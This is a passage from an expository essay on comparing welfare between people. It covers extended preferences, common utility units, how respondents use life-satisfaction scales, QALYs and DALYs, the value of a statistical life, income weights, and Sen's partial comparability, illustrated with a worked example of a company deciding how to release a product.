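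Greaves and Lederman explain how Makena can have a preference about being Laurence, although she could not possibly be Laurence, by comparing it to a kind of belief. The philosopher John Perry described knowing that someone in a supermarket was spilling sugar without realising that it was himself. The belief that he himself is making a mess differs from the belief that somebody is, and a preference about who to be can differ in the same way from a preference about the world. Makena can have such a preference while knowing that she is Makena, just as a sick person can prefer to be well. Adler is more doubtful that one can put oneself fully in another person's shoes, because the other person may have characteristics that one could not acquire without ceasing to be oneself. He therefore bases extended preferences on sympathy.

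Hausman objects that a bystander's extended preference for being Ira or Jill does not determine which of them is better off. The bystander may prefer Jill's life because it is nobler, even though it is worse for her. If he prefers Ira's life because he thinks Ira is better off, his preference comes from the comparison and cannot be the basis for it.

Harsanyi hoped to avoid the question by arguing that everyone has the same extended preferences. People's tastes differ because of their genes and upbringing, so he thought that including those causes in the description of each life would remove the disagreement. In *Extended preferences* (1998), the philosopher John Broome argues that this is a mistake. Greaves and Lederman use an example of his in which Olga values intellectual achievement and Neil values high earnings. Olga would rather be an academic with an academic's upbringing and tastes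 than a banker with a banker's, and Neil would rather be the banker. Their own upbringings still shape their preferences, even though the descriptions of both lives include upbringing. Broome takes the failure of extended preferences to refute the view that all information about welfare comes from preferences.

If extended preferences differ, somebody has to combine them into one ranking of who is better off. In a companion paper, *Aggregating extended preferences* (2016), Greaves and Lederman show that this leads to a version of Arrow's problem, and recommend giving up independence to escape it. But they think extended preferences face a worse difficulty. Suppose that Makena and Laurence each prefer situation w to situation z for themselves. Everybody, including the two of them, would rather be Makena in z than Laurence in w, and would rather be Laurence in z than Makena in w. If we respect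 what people want for their own lives, and also any preference that everybody shares, the ranking goes round in a circle:

Makena in w > Makena in z > Laurence in w > Laurence in z > Makena in w

To avoid the circularity, we could require everyone to agree with Makena about which situation is better for Makena. But Olga could be informed and consistent and still think so little of a banker's values that she would rather live as an academic even if she had Neil's tastes. If we count such preferences, the resulting account of welfare can override what Neil wants for his own life, so it is no longer a preference account.

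A defender could say that rational people must follow the facts about what is better for whom, including the fact that Neil's own preferences decide what is better for Neil. This protects Neil but makes most lives incomparable. One life can be better than another only if no rational person strictly prefers the other, so if even one rational person regards education as a curse, we can't say that more educated lives are better, other things being equal.

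The remaining option is to say that all fully rational people have the same extended preferences because they all know which lives are better. Greaves and Lederman compare this to saying that 1 + 1 = 2 because rational people believe it, and then defining rational people as those who believe the truths of mathematics. They recommend that supporters of the preference account rely instead on common scales or on basic facts about the strength of desire.

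### A common unit

Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, start from people's ordinary preferences and ask when we can treat them as measured on one scale. They require a common unit. Suppose one more unit of some good always adds one to Clara's utility and one to Dan's. Then a gain of three for Clara and a loss of three for Dan are each worth three units of that good.

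The unit does not have to be a physical good. It can be any standard way of changing a situation, written φₜ for a change of t units, as long as a change of two units followed by one of three is the same as a change of five. People's utilities are comparable if, for every person i, every situation x and every feasible t,

uᵢ(φₜ(x)) = uᵢ(x) + t

Everyone must therefore prefer more of the unit to less, and adding the same amount to two options must not change anyone's preference between them. Some groups have no common unit, for instance when there is a situation that no change could improve for everybody at once. Where a common unit exists, Caradonna and Raines prove a version of d'Aspremont and Gevers's result in favour of the plain sum. D'Aspremont and Gevers assumed that gains and losses were comparable between people, whereas here the common unit justifies that assumption.

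But several units may be available, and they can support different decisions. Suppose Clara and Dan will each receive the same prize, which could be £0, £50 or £100. On a scale from 0 for £0 to 1 for £100, £50 is worth 0.9 to Clara and 0.2 to Dan. They can either take £50 each for certain or toss one coin that gives them both £100 or both nothing.

| What a unit adds | Rule | £50 for certain | Coin toss | Better option |
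|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability moved from £0 to £100 | Zero-one sum | 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 | £50 |
| Probability moved from £0 to £50 | Weighted sum | 0.9/0.9 + 0.2/0.2 = 2.0 | 0.5/0.9 + 0.5/0.2 = 3.1 | Coin toss |
| Probability moved from £50 to £100 | Weighted sum | 0.9/0.1 + 0.2/0.8 = 9.3 | 0.5/0.1 + 0.5/0.8 = 5.6 | £50 |
| The same percentage increase in every chance of more than £0 | Nash product | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | Coin toss |

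The weighted sums are the kind that Harsanyi's theorem supports, and the unit determines the weights. The Nash product, named after the mathematician John Nash, is the multiplying rule with the worst outcome as everyone's zero. It is also equivalent to a sum, because multiplying gains ranks options the same way as adding their logarithms. Caradonna and Raines prove that if people's attitudes to gambles are varied enough, the only possible units are these kinds and mixtures of them. This excludes most ways of assigning numbers to preferences, but it leaves both options open in this example. Caradonna and Raines accept that choosing a unit requires further economic or ethical considerations.

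They also say that their theory does not measure what people feel. It shows when a planner can consistently treat gains and losses as amounts of the same thing. The definition even allows the view of Robbins's visitor. Suppose that each person cares only about his own income, and let one unit be a change that gives the visitor £1 and a member of the lower caste £10. This change raises each man's utility by one, so it is a common unit, and a pound for the visitor counts ten times as much as a pound for the other man. The unit is consistent, though we can still object that it is unjust or that the two men feel much the same about money.

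The company's plain sum also has a common unit, since an extra healthy year adds one to anyone's total. Suppose that each user prefers more healthy years to fewer, and that everyone would otherwise have 80 over a lifetime, so those who die have already had 40. The company could just as consistently count equal percentage increases in healthy life as equal, which means adding logarithms. The full release then has gains of 12.5 and losses of 13.9, for a net −1.4, while the restricted release nets 7.5 − 1.4 = +6.1. The full release is therefore better than holding back when the unit is a year but worse when it is a percentage, although no user's preferences have changed.

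Money does not guarantee a common unit either. In one of Caradonna and Raines's examples, a government chooses between two taxes that raise the same revenue from three households. Economists often measure a household's welfare by the income it would need, at a fixed set of prices, to be as well off as it is. By that measure, the first tax costs the households 1.55 in total and the second costs them 1.31. But the measure does not give the households a common unit of welfare, even though it uses the same prices for all of them. If one unit is instead a fixed percentage increase in everything a household consumes, the utilities are comparable, and the loss is smaller under the first tax (0.65) than under the second (0.88).

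### Comparing feelings or circumstances instead

Hausman's argument works because, on the preference account, a person's welfare is only a position on her own scale. Pleasure and pain are more than positions on a scale. If Ira and Jill have equally intense pain for equally long, then on a hedonist account curing it helps them equally, whatever else Jill has imagined. On an objective-list account, the cure helps them equally if it restores the same health and lets them do the same things. Greaves and Lederman point out that hedonists can base comparisons on the similarity of people's brain states, and objective-list theorists can base them on people's circumstances more generally.

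Hedonists still have to answer Robbins and Jevons. Even if we could observe all of everyone's choices, facial expressions, heartbeats and brain activity, as List imagines, we would still have to assume that the same readings go with the same amount of pleasure in different people. That seems reasonable for two people with similar nervous systems. The economist Ng (1997) also thinks it is a mistake to avoid subjective ideas such as happiness, or comparing happiness between people, where preference and choice are not enough. But these comparisons still rest on an assumption about how feelings relate to bodies, and survey evidence needs a similar assumption about how feelings relate to answers.

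Evidence is easier to get for objective lists. Comparing two people's incomes, or their access to health care, raises only practical difficulties, as List notes. It is harder to show that the items on the list are what matters for welfare and to weight them, for instance by saying how much friendship makes up for a year of poor health. Hausman's third premise can be a problem here again, since Weintraub argues that it would undermine other plausible accounts of what is good for people, not just the preference account. If we use the same weights for everybody, we may count things as benefits to people who do not want them. If we instead base the weights on each person's preferences, we again need a way to compare Ira's scale with Jill's.

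## How welfare is compared in practice: surveys, health measures and money

Governments routinely weigh some people's welfare against other people's, although philosophers disagree about whether this can be done. Some officials use surveys of life satisfaction, while others count years of healthy life or estimate what people would pay to avoid a risk. Each method assumes a rate for trading one person's welfare against another's, and researchers have tried to find out how far off that rate might be.

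### Life-satisfaction surveys

In a typical survey, people answer the question "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?" on a scale from 0 to 10. Researchers average the answers for a group or estimate how they vary with income, health or employment. If unemployed people answered 0.6 points lower than similar people in work, and people with twice the income answered 0.2 points higher, researchers would say that losing a job is as bad as having one's income halved three times.

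Fabian et al. (2024) list the assumptions behind this use of the answers. The steps on the scale must be equal in size, different people must use the scale in the same way, and each person must keep using it in the same way over time. If Dan answers 6 where Clara would answer 7 in the same state, we will get their levels wrong. If his answers move twice as far as hers for the same change, we will get their gains and losses wrong.

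Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, measured differences in how people use rating scales by asking them to rate things that are the same for everyone. The respondents were American workers on an online task site, 3,358 of whom passed the quality checks. They rated their own lives on a scale from 0 to 100 and answered 18 calibration questions on the same scale. Nine were visual, such as how dark a grey circle is or how curvy a line is. The other nine described a situation, such as a certain kind of trouble remembering things, and asked people to rate it as if it were their own. Everybody saw the same circle, so a person who rated it higher than others did probably tends to give higher numbers.

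Answers from different groups of people were related almost in a straight line, so two numbers per person are enough to describe how they use the scale. Leaving out random error, a person's answer r is

r = γ + α + β(w − γ)

Here w is the answer an average respondent would give in the same situation, and γ is a fixed point near 60. The shifter α moves all of someone's answers up or down, and the stretcher β spreads them out or squeezes them together. Shifters had a standard deviation of 7.9 points, and 95% of stretchers were between 0.4 and 1.6. Suppose two people's satisfaction falls by what an average respondent would call 10 points. Someone with a stretcher of 0.4 reports a fall of 4 points, and someone with a stretcher of 1.6 reports a fall of 16, so each point the first person reports represents four times as large a change as each point the second reports.

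Groups differ much less than individuals do in how they use the scale. Age, income, education and other surveyed characteristics explain only 7% of the variance in shifters and 14% of the variance in stretchers. When Benjamin and colleagues corrected for scale use, the estimated links between these characteristics and life satisfaction barely changed. Some of the links with anxiety did change, because groups' scale use differs more near 55, the average anxiety answer, than near 70, the average life-satisfaction answer. The corrections also more than halved the variance of well-being across people, but about four fifths of that reduction came from removing random error in the answers, so random error is a bigger problem than scale use when comparing two individuals.

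There is good evidence that the correction works for things we can check. Respondents also rated their own height from 0 to 100 and gave it in feet and inches. Agreement between the two answers, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.49 to 0.85 after the correction. For weight, it rose from 0.40 to 0.91. But the correction covers only the habits people have across every kind of question, which account for about three fifths of the differences in scale use. It also doesn't resolve Jevons's worry about sensitive minds, since two people who give a circle the same rating may still differ in how intensely they feel.

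### Can relabelling the scale reverse the results?

Even if everyone used the scale in the same way, its steps might not be equal. Suppose everyone in one town answers 6, while in another town half the people answer 4 and half answer 7. The first town has the higher average, 6 to 5.5. But if the step from 6 to 7 is really three times as large as the other steps, we should relabel 7 as 9. This keeps the answers in the same order, but the second town now has the higher average, 6.5 to 6, even though nobody has changed their answer.

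Bond and Lang (2018), in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, show how general the problem is. Suppose that happiness h follows a bell curve in each of two groups, that group A has the higher mean μ, and that group B has the larger variance σ². Replacing h by e^(ch), for some positive number c, stretches the top of the scale and keeps everyone in order. Group B then has the higher average whenever

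c > 2(μ_A − μ_B) ÷ (σ_B² − σ_A²)

With means of 1.0 and 0.8 and variances of 1.0 and 1.4, the ranking reverses at c = 1. At that value, happiness in both groups is still less skewed than US incomes. If group A has the larger variance, stretching the bottom of the scale also reverses the ranking.

They then re-examined nine well-known findings, including the effects of marriage, children and disability on happiness. None held without some assumption about how happiness is distributed. One was the Easterlin paradox, the finding that Americans have not become happier as the country has grown richer. Moderately stretching the bottom of the scale makes the link between national income and happiness positive, but making it statistically significant takes a much larger stretch. Where the data allowed, they also tested whether different groups report happiness in the same way, and rejected this every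 time. Those tests assume that happiness follows a bell curve or a simple transformation of one, so a rejection might also mean that this assumption is wrong.

Kaiser and Vendrik (2021), in *How threatening are transformations of happiness scales to subjective wellbeing research*, reply that reversals require people to use the scale very unevenly, and that reversals are impossible or implausible for many characteristics in a large German survey. A reversal is impossible if, at every point on the scale, one group is less likely than the other to score above that point. The two towns do not meet this condition because the second has fewer people above 5 but more above 6.

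Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, asked 1,127 people in Britain and the United States to place the numbers from 0 to 10 along a line, with gaps that reflected how they had used the numbers. They scored each person's gaps from 0, for equal steps, to 1, for a scale with a single jump. Among those who passed the checks, 36% said they had meant the steps to be equal. After corrections for careless answers, the average score was 0.17, about the same as for the scale that reversed the order of the two towns.

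Published findings withstood relabelling better than the town example did. The same researchers reproduced 28,522 estimates from 73 economics papers on well-being. About 60% of the estimates could be reversed in direction by some relabelling, but only 25% could be reversed by a relabelling as mild as those people seem to use. Mild relabelling reversed almost none of the statistically significant estimates on which the papers based their conclusions.

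The exchange rates were much less reliable. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that the amount of income needed to make up for unemployment varies a great deal even when the scale is only mildly relabelled. Surveys are therefore better evidence that unemployment is bad for people than of how much income would make up for it. Barrington-Leigh (2024) adds that many people use only a few numbers on the scale, that education helps predict who does this, and that researchers have underestimated the effect of income on well-being as a result.

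Comparing medians would avoid the relabelling problem, because the person in the middle stays there however we stretch the scale. But a median ignores how much anyone else gains or loses, so it can't help us weigh a few grave harms against many small benefits. Even a perfect scale would leave open whether a rise from 3 to 4 matters as much as one from 8 to 9. *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025) describes an experiment in which people chose between societies without knowing their own place in them. It reports that they were averse to inequality in life satisfaction, which a plain sum of points ignores.

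### Years of healthy life

Health economists use a scale on which full health is 1 and being dead is 0. One way to place a condition on it, called the time trade-off, is to ask people how many years in full health would be as good as ten years with the condition. Someone who says ten years with chronic pain are as good as eight healthy ones gives chronic pain a weight of 0.8. Multiplying years by their weight gives quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), so curing this person's pain for five years gains 5 × (1 − 0.8) = 1 QALY.

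The disability-adjusted life-year, or DALY, counts losses instead of gains. It adds the years people lose by dying early to the years they live in poor health, with each year in poor health multiplied by a disability weight from 0 for full health to 1 for a loss as bad as death. The deaths under the full release, for example, account for 800 DALYs.

The time trade-off compares two futures for one person. Analysts compare people afterwards, when they treat the distance from death to full health as the same for everyone. This resembles the zero-one rule that Hausman criticised, but it is less strange, because death and full health are much the same for Ira as for Jill, and the luxuries Jill has imagined no longer matter. Still, a year of full health may add more to the life of someone with friends and absorbing work than to that of someone who is lonely and bored. QALYs and DALYs ignore such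 differences, and many people think a public health service should too.

The Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates the harm done by diseases around the world, has tested how far people in different countries agree about disability weights. For *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury*, Salomon, Vos and colleagues (2012) interviewed 13,902 people in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and surveyed another 16,328 people online. Respondents read short descriptions of two people and said which was healthier. The more evenly their answers split, the closer the two conditions probably are in severity. The researchers used these answers to estimate the relative severity of 220 conditions. Each survey's results correlated at 0.9 or higher with the pooled results, except in Bangladesh, where the correlation was 0.75.

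That agreement is impressive, but it covers only which conditions are worse and how they are spaced relative to each other. People could still disagree about how bad any of them is compared with death, because a correlation stays the same if one country's numbers are all twice as large as another's. To fix the distance to death, the researchers used a different kind of question, which only the online respondents answered, such as whether it would do more good to prevent 1,000 rapid deaths or 5,000 cases of a lasting illness. Someone who finds these equally good gives the illness a weight of 1,000 ÷ 5,000 = 0.2. In *Disability weights in the Global Burden of Disease 2010* (2013), the health economist Erik Nord objected that the study had overstated international agreement and that the meaning of its weights was unclear.

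The wording of the questions greatly affects the weights. Blindness had a weight of about 0.6 in earlier rounds of the study and about 0.2 in the new one. The weight fell because respondents in the new round judged who was healthier, and one can reasonably think that a blind person is in fairly good health but that going blind is a great misfortune. If we used these weights to compare people, one death would count as much as 1.7 lifelong cases of blindness under the old weight, or five under the new one, assuming the same number of years at stake.

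Most of the people who set such weights do not have the conditions they are judging. Albrecht and Devlieger, in *The disability paradox* (1999), interviewed 153 disabled people and reported that 54% of those with serious and lasting disabilities called their quality of life good or excellent. Disabled critics of QALYs argue that the public underrates their lives, and that this gives them lower priority for treatment. If paraplegia had a weight of 0.7, extending a paraplegic person's life by ten years would count as 7 QALYs, while doing the same for someone in full health would count as 10.

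But using disabled people's own ratings also, awkwardly, reduces the measured benefit of preventing disability. If people with paraplegia rate their lives at 0.95, a programme that prevents paraplegia gains only 0.05 QALYs a year for each person it protects, instead of 0.3. One response is to count every extra year of life equally, whoever lives it, and use the weights only for improvements in health. This protects disabled patients, but it no longer measures all gains on a single scale.

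It is also hard to tell why the ratings differ. Disabled people may have found new ways to do what they care about that others fail to imagine. They may also have changed what they mean by "good", a possibility Benjamin and colleagues mention for any major life event after which reported well-being recovers. Bond and Lang (2016), in a draft of their article on happiness scales, rejected the joint assumption that happiness follows a bell curve and that disabled and non-disabled people report it in the same way. If the two groups use the words differently, neither group's ratings can simply replace the other's.

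### What people will pay for safety

To put a money value on safety, economists usually start from what people accept in exchange for risk. Suppose that jobs with an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of death each year pay $1,420 a year more than similar jobs. Each year, ten thousand workers in these jobs together earn an extra $14.2 million, and on average one more of them dies. Economists call the $14.2 million the value of a statistical life. It is the total price of many small risks that add up to one expected death, not a sum for which any worker has agreed to die.

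The US Department of Transportation currently values a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025 (*Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis*, 2021, updated March 2026). The figure for 2012 was $9.1 million, and the department has since adjusted it for prices and real incomes. The underlying evidence is not very precise. Under the department's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016*, when the central figure was $9.6 million, analysts were also to check their results with $5.4 million and $13.4 million. The same guidance values injuries as fractions of a death, using estimates of lost QALYs. A serious injury counts as 0.105 of a death, or about $1.5 million at the current figure, and a minor one as 0.003. For comparison, the catastrophe thresholds in the Californian and New York AI laws put more than 50 deaths or serious injuries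 alongside more than $1 billion of damage, or about $20 million per person (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, 2026).

A little algebra shows where the comparison between people enters. Let u(y) be the welfare that someone gets from living with income y, and d the welfare they would have if they died. If the risk of death is small, the most they will pay for each unit of reduction in it is roughly

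value of a statistical life = [u(y) − d] ÷ u′(y)

The top of the fraction is the welfare a person loses by dying. The bottom, u′(y), is the welfare an extra dollar adds, which is smaller for the rich. Suppose two people would lose the same amount of welfare by dying, but one earns $100,000 and the other $25,000, and an extra dollar adds four times as much to the poorer one's welfare. The richer one will then pay four times as much for the same reduction in the risk of death, even though the welfare at stake is the same. The difference seems to be smaller in real data. Viscusi and Aldy's review *The Value of a Statistical Life* (2003) implies that someone with four times the income pays about twice as much.

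An analyst who adds up everyone's willingness to pay therefore gives the rich more weight. In *What is the General Welfare?*, Manski (2025) discusses a review of criminal-justice policy by Domínguez-Rivera and Raphael, who admit that this method would recommend moving police officers from a poor neighbourhood to a wealthy one. They defend the method by appealing to Kaldor and Hicks's compensation test, but Manski points out that the compensation is fictional, so the poor neighbourhood would lose police officers and get no money for them.

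The Department of Transportation avoids part of the problem by using one figure for everybody, whatever their income. Other benefits, such as time and convenience, may still be worth more dollars to the rich. To correct for this, analysts can multiply each person's dollars by an income weight:

weight = (median income ÷ person's income)^ε

The exponent ε measures how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as income rises. If ε is 0, all dollars count equally. If it is 1, a dollar for someone with half the median income counts twice as much as a dollar for someone at the median.

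| Income | Weight if ε = 1 | Weight if ε = 1.4 | Weight if ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the median | 2 | 2.6 | 4 |
| Median | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Twice the median | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Four times the median | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.06 |

In the release decision, the choice of ε could settle whether to lift the restrictions. Lifting them adds 4 million users and 18 deaths, and at $14.2 million each the deaths cost $256 million. Suppose the new users all have four times the median income and would each pay $80 for their extra 53 minutes, while those who die have median incomes. Without weights, the gains are worth $320 million, and the company should lift the restrictions. The gains fall to $80 million if ε is 1 and $46 million if it is 1.4, and in either case the company should keep the restrictions.

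American policy on these weights changed twice between 2023 and 2025. In November 2023 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal regulation, revised Circular A-4, its instructions for cost-benefit analysis. The revision allowed agencies to use income weights and suggested an ε of 1.4. In January 2025 the president ordered the office to revoke the revision and restore the 2003 version, which calls for a separate description of who gains and who loses but does not call for income weights. An agency that follows the 2003 version can still report that a rule helps the rich at the expense of the poor, but its headline total counts every dollar equally.

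### How wide a range is left

Comparisons are most secure when people in similar positions suffer the same grave harm. All the health measures, and the Department of Transportation's figure, count one 40-year-old's death the same as another's. This is partly a convention, but few people would want to change it, and I know of no measurement that gives a strong reason to.

Valuing lives differently by age is more controversial. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission had decided to value a child's life at twice an adult's, but in February 2026 it went back to one value for all ages (Federal Register, 2026).

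Estimates of how bad one harm is relative to another vary more when the harms are less alike. People judge one death to be as bad as two cases of blindness or as bad as five, depending on how researchers word the question. A point of life satisfaction can mean four times as much in one person's answers as in another's, though the gap is much smaller between averages for large groups. An extra dollar for someone with a quarter of another person's income may count the same as a dollar for the other person (ε = 0) or 16 times as much (ε = 2), where ε measures how quickly the value of extra money falls as income rises.

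Small harms and benefits are the hardest to compare with anything else. On a scale that runs to death, hardly anyone would notice the difference between a weight of 0.01 and 0.02 for a mild condition, but the higher weight doubles the total harm from the condition, which may decide the comparison when there are millions of patients. The 53 minutes in the release decision are an extreme case. They would not change anyone's answer on a scale from 0 to 10, and nobody can say whether ten years with a slight ailment are as good as ten healthy years less 53 minutes. Yet the deaths under the full release outweigh its benefits if the minutes are worth even 21% less than the plain sum assumes.

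## Deciding with only rough comparisons

We may be unable to tell whether 53 minutes of health are worth 21% less than the plain sum assumes, but we can much more easily reject extreme values, such as a thousandth or a thousand times what the sum assumes. Until 1970, most economists assumed either that people's welfare is fully comparable or that it is not comparable at all. Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, argued that many ordinary judgements need only partial comparability, and developed a continuum of assumptions between the two extremes.

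In a Nobel lecture, Sen (1999) illustrates this with the burning of Rome. We can be confident that the emperor Nero gained less from the fire than all the other Romans together lost, even if we cannot match his feelings with theirs unit for unit. Suppose Nero gained 1,000 units on his own scale and 500,000 other Romans each lost 10 on theirs. His gain would exceed their losses only if one of his units were worth more than 5,000 of theirs. By comparison, the visitor in Robbins's example, who thought his caste superior, claimed a ratio of ten.

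### Letting the weights vary

Sen's model keeps the weighted sum but does not require a single correct set of weights. Each person's weight may lie anywhere within a range, and x is better than y only if x has the larger sum for every permitted set of weights w:

Σᵢ wᵢuᵢ(x) > Σᵢ wᵢuᵢ(y) for every permitted w

If some permitted weights favour x and others favour y, the two options are unranked.

In the earlier example of Clara and Dan, option x gives Clara 2 units and Dan 5, and option y gives them 4 each. We now add option z, which gives Clara 5 and Dan 1. Clara's units have a weight of 1, and the table shows what we can conclude from different limits on the weight of Dan's units.

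| Weight of Dan's units | Pairs we can rank |
|---|---|
| Any positive number | None |
| 0.4 to 2.5 | y above z |
| 0.67 to 1.5 | y above z, y above x |
| 0.8 to 1.25 | All three: y, then x, then z |
| Exactly 1 | All three: y (8), x (7), z (6) |

The top row shows the Pareto ranking, which assumes no comparability. One option beats another only if it is better for someone and worse for nobody, because anyone who loses might have a weight large enough to outweigh all the gains. The bottom row shows the utilitarian ranking, which puts every pair in order. Narrowing the range of weights can only add to the pairs we can rank, since an option that wins for every weight in a wide range also wins for every weight in a narrower one. In this example, the ranking is complete well before the range narrows to a single number. Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons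 of well-being*, likewise finds that very weak assumptions about comparability can eliminate most of the options that survive the Pareto test.

Two unranked options are not equally good. If x and z were equally good, giving Clara an extra 0.1 under z would make z better. But if Dan's weight can be anything from 0.67 to 1.5, x and z remain unranked after that improvement, because x is still better when his weight is 1 and z is better when it is 0.7.

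*Interpersonal Comparison and Partial Comparability* (Sen, 1972) is a one-page correction to the original article. Other economists developed the model. In *Degrees of Cardinality and Aggregate Partial Orderings*, Blackorby (1975) let people's weights depend on the options, so that in one sense someone who feels more strongly about a choice has more say in it. Blackorby also worked out the minimum comparison between people needed to rank a given pair of options. For instance, to rank y above x, we need to know only that one of Dan's units is worth less than two of Clara's.

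### The release decision with a range

In the release decision, let k be the weight on the users' small gains, relative to a weight of 1 on the losses of those who die. The plain sum uses k = 1. The critic who counts a year lost to death double in effect uses k = 0.5, because halving the gains ranks the options the same way as doubling the losses. Suppose the company cannot rule out any value of k from 0.5 to 1.5.

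| k | Full release: 1,000k − 800 | Restricted release: 600k − 80 | Holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −300 | +220 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0 | +400 | 0 |
| 1 | +200 | +520 | 0 |
| 1.5 | +700 | +820 | 0 |
| 1.8 | +1,000 | +1,000 | 0 |
| 2 | +1,200 | +1,120 | 0 |

The restricted release is better than both alternatives throughout the range of k. The full release is better than holding back if k is above 0.8 and worse if it is below, so those two options are unranked, but the company doesn't need to rank them to choose the restricted release.

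As Blackorby's approach suggests, we can also use the options to work out how precise the comparison needs to be. The restricted release is better than holding back if k is above 0.13, and better than the full release if k is below 1.8. These limits are easier to judge as numbers of people. The restricted release benefits 3 million users for every death, while lifting the restrictions would benefit only about 222,000 more users for every extra death. The restricted release is therefore best if a death is worse than 222,000 people each missing 53 minutes, but not as bad as 3 million people each missing them. The company does not have to decide whether the right number is 400,000, as the plain sum implies, or 800,000, as the critic believes, because both are within this range.

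The calculation gives the same weight to everyone who gains. If each person's weight can instead vary separately from 0.5 to 1.5, including the weights of those who die, the 400 healthy life-years gained by lifting the restrictions could count for as much as 600, and the 720 lost for as little as 360. The restricted and full releases would then be unranked, but the restricted release would still beat holding back, by at least 300 to 120.

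Whether the weights should vary separately depends on what we are unsure about. If we are unsure how intensely different people feel things, the unfavourable case requires all 4 million extra users to be at one extreme and all 18 people who die to be at the other, which is very unlikely. But if we are unsure how a tiny gain compares with a death, that uncertainty affects all the users in the same way, and a single k represents it well.

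### Past and future selves

Sen's model takes a range as given and does not explain how anyone could know it. Pivato tries to explain where rough comparisons come from. He describes a person's situation as a pair (ψ, φ), where ψ is the person's mind, including personality, beliefs, desires and memories, and φ is their physical circumstances, such as health and wealth. An interpersonal comparison ranks these pairs, but may leave some unranked against each other. It must satisfy two conditions. First, when it compares different circumstances for the same mind, it must agree with that mind's own ranking. Second, for any two people, whatever the first person's situation, there must be circumstances that would make the second at least as well off as the first, and circumstances that would make the second no better off.

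Pivato's main evidence that we can compare different minds is that people do it within their own lives. A woman who says she enjoys playing the piano more now than she did as a teenager is comparing two minds with different tastes and abilities. People also compare minds when they plan. Someone who saves for old age may expect to get more from the money later than now, and someone who starts therapy or a degree is partly choosing what sort of person to become. Pivato argues that if people can compare minds as different as these, they can plausibly compare some minds that belong to other people.

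A sceptic like Robbins, who allowed comparisons within one life, could reply that the woman remembers being a teenager but has never been Dan. That is a fair objection to the piano example, although her memories may be unreliable because she looks back on her teenage pleasures with adult tastes. The objection is weaker against planning, because a 30-year-old has no memories of being 70 and much of what she knows about it comes from people that age. If she can use what they tell her to judge how well off she will be, it is hard to see why she can't use it to judge how well off they are.

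Sen cites a related argument by the philosopher Donald Davidson, who doubted that we could understand much about other people's minds without comparing them with our own. Neither argument shows that the comparisons are precise.

### Vaguer comparisons between less similar minds

It may seem safe to say that one person is better off than another if he scores higher on every measure of quality of life. Pivato uses a result of the economists Pattanaik and Xu to show that even this can conflict with people's own priorities. Suppose that the only measures are health and education, in that order, and that Clara cares more about health and Dan about education. We then get a circle in which each situation is better than the next:

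Dan at (1, 2) > Dan at (2.01, 1.01) > Clara at (2, 1) > Clara at (1.01, 2.01) > Dan at (1, 2)

The first step follows from Dan's priorities and the third from Clara's. In the other two steps, one person scores slightly higher than the other on both measures. We could break this circle by requiring a clear margin on every measure, but the more people's priorities differ, the larger the margin has to be.

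This fits a more general proposal, that comparisons become vaguer as minds become less alike. In one of Pivato's examples, everyone's welfare has the same zero, perhaps the value of permanent unconsciousness, but people's units differ in size by an unknown amount. The possible difference grows with the psychological distance d between two people. If Clara's welfare is r₁ and Dan's is r₂, and neither is negative, Dan is definitely better off only if

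r₂ > cᵈ × r₁

where c is a constant greater than 1. Suppose c is 1.1, Clara is at 20 and Dan is at 30. At a distance of 4, Dan needs more than 29.3 to be definitely better off, so he is. At a distance of 5 he needs more than 32.2, and we can't tell who is better off. But someone above zero is better off than someone below it at any distance, because changing the size of a unit never moves anyone across zero.

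Pivato also considers how comparisons might extend from similar minds to very different ones. Each person may be able to compare accurately only minds close to her own. But Clara can compare herself with someone slightly different, who can compare himself with someone slightly different again, and so on until Dan. If each link could be wrong by a factor of 1.1, the whole comparison could be wrong by a factor of 1.77 after six links and 1.95 after seven. In the release decision, if six links connected the users who gain to those who die, k would stay below 1.8 and the restricted release would still be best. With seven links, the restricted and full releases would be unranked. These are worst cases, since errors in different links may cancel out.

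The proposal explains why most people are more confident in comparing two sisters than two strangers from distant countries. However, nobody has a measure of psychological distance, and the idea could be abused. Robbins's visitor could claim that the lower castes have such different minds from his that nobody can say whether a policy hurts them more than it helps him. The model would then give him a reason to leave more policies unranked, which would suit him if he is already better off. It would not give him a reason to count their welfare for less, since a wide range allows their units to be larger than his as well as smaller.

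### Who sets the range?

When researchers use surveys and health measures to compare welfare, two estimates of the same exchange rate can differ by a factor of two or more, but the company still has to decide where its range should end. Pivato describes one way to do this, which is to appoint a jury whose members each make complete comparisons. The jury ranks one person above another only if all its members agree. A majority is not enough, because majority judgements, like majority votes, can be circular, with A judged better off than B, B better off than C, and C better off than A. Requiring two thirds of the jurors to agree doesn't prevent this, because each of these judgements can have the support of two jurors out of three.

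Unanimity gives a lot of power to whoever chooses the jury. Suppose the jurors' values of k run from 0.5 to 1.5, and the company adds a juror who puts k at 2. The full release, previously ranked below the restricted one, is now unranked against it, and the company may feel free to choose it. Adding a juror who puts k at 0.1 would have the opposite effect, because the restricted release would no longer beat holding back. Someone who thinks that minutes of health can never add up to a death in effect sets k at 0.

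These disagreements are about values as much as measurement. Miyagishima and Yoshida (2026), in *Separable social welfare evaluation without completeness*, develop rankings that leave some pairs of options unranked, for cases such as pandemic response, where people disagree about how much inequality matters. A range that covers such disagreements shows which choices everyone can accept for their own reasons, but it no longer estimates a single quantity. More research might persuade people that a gain is larger than they thought, but it need not change how much weight they give to the worse off.

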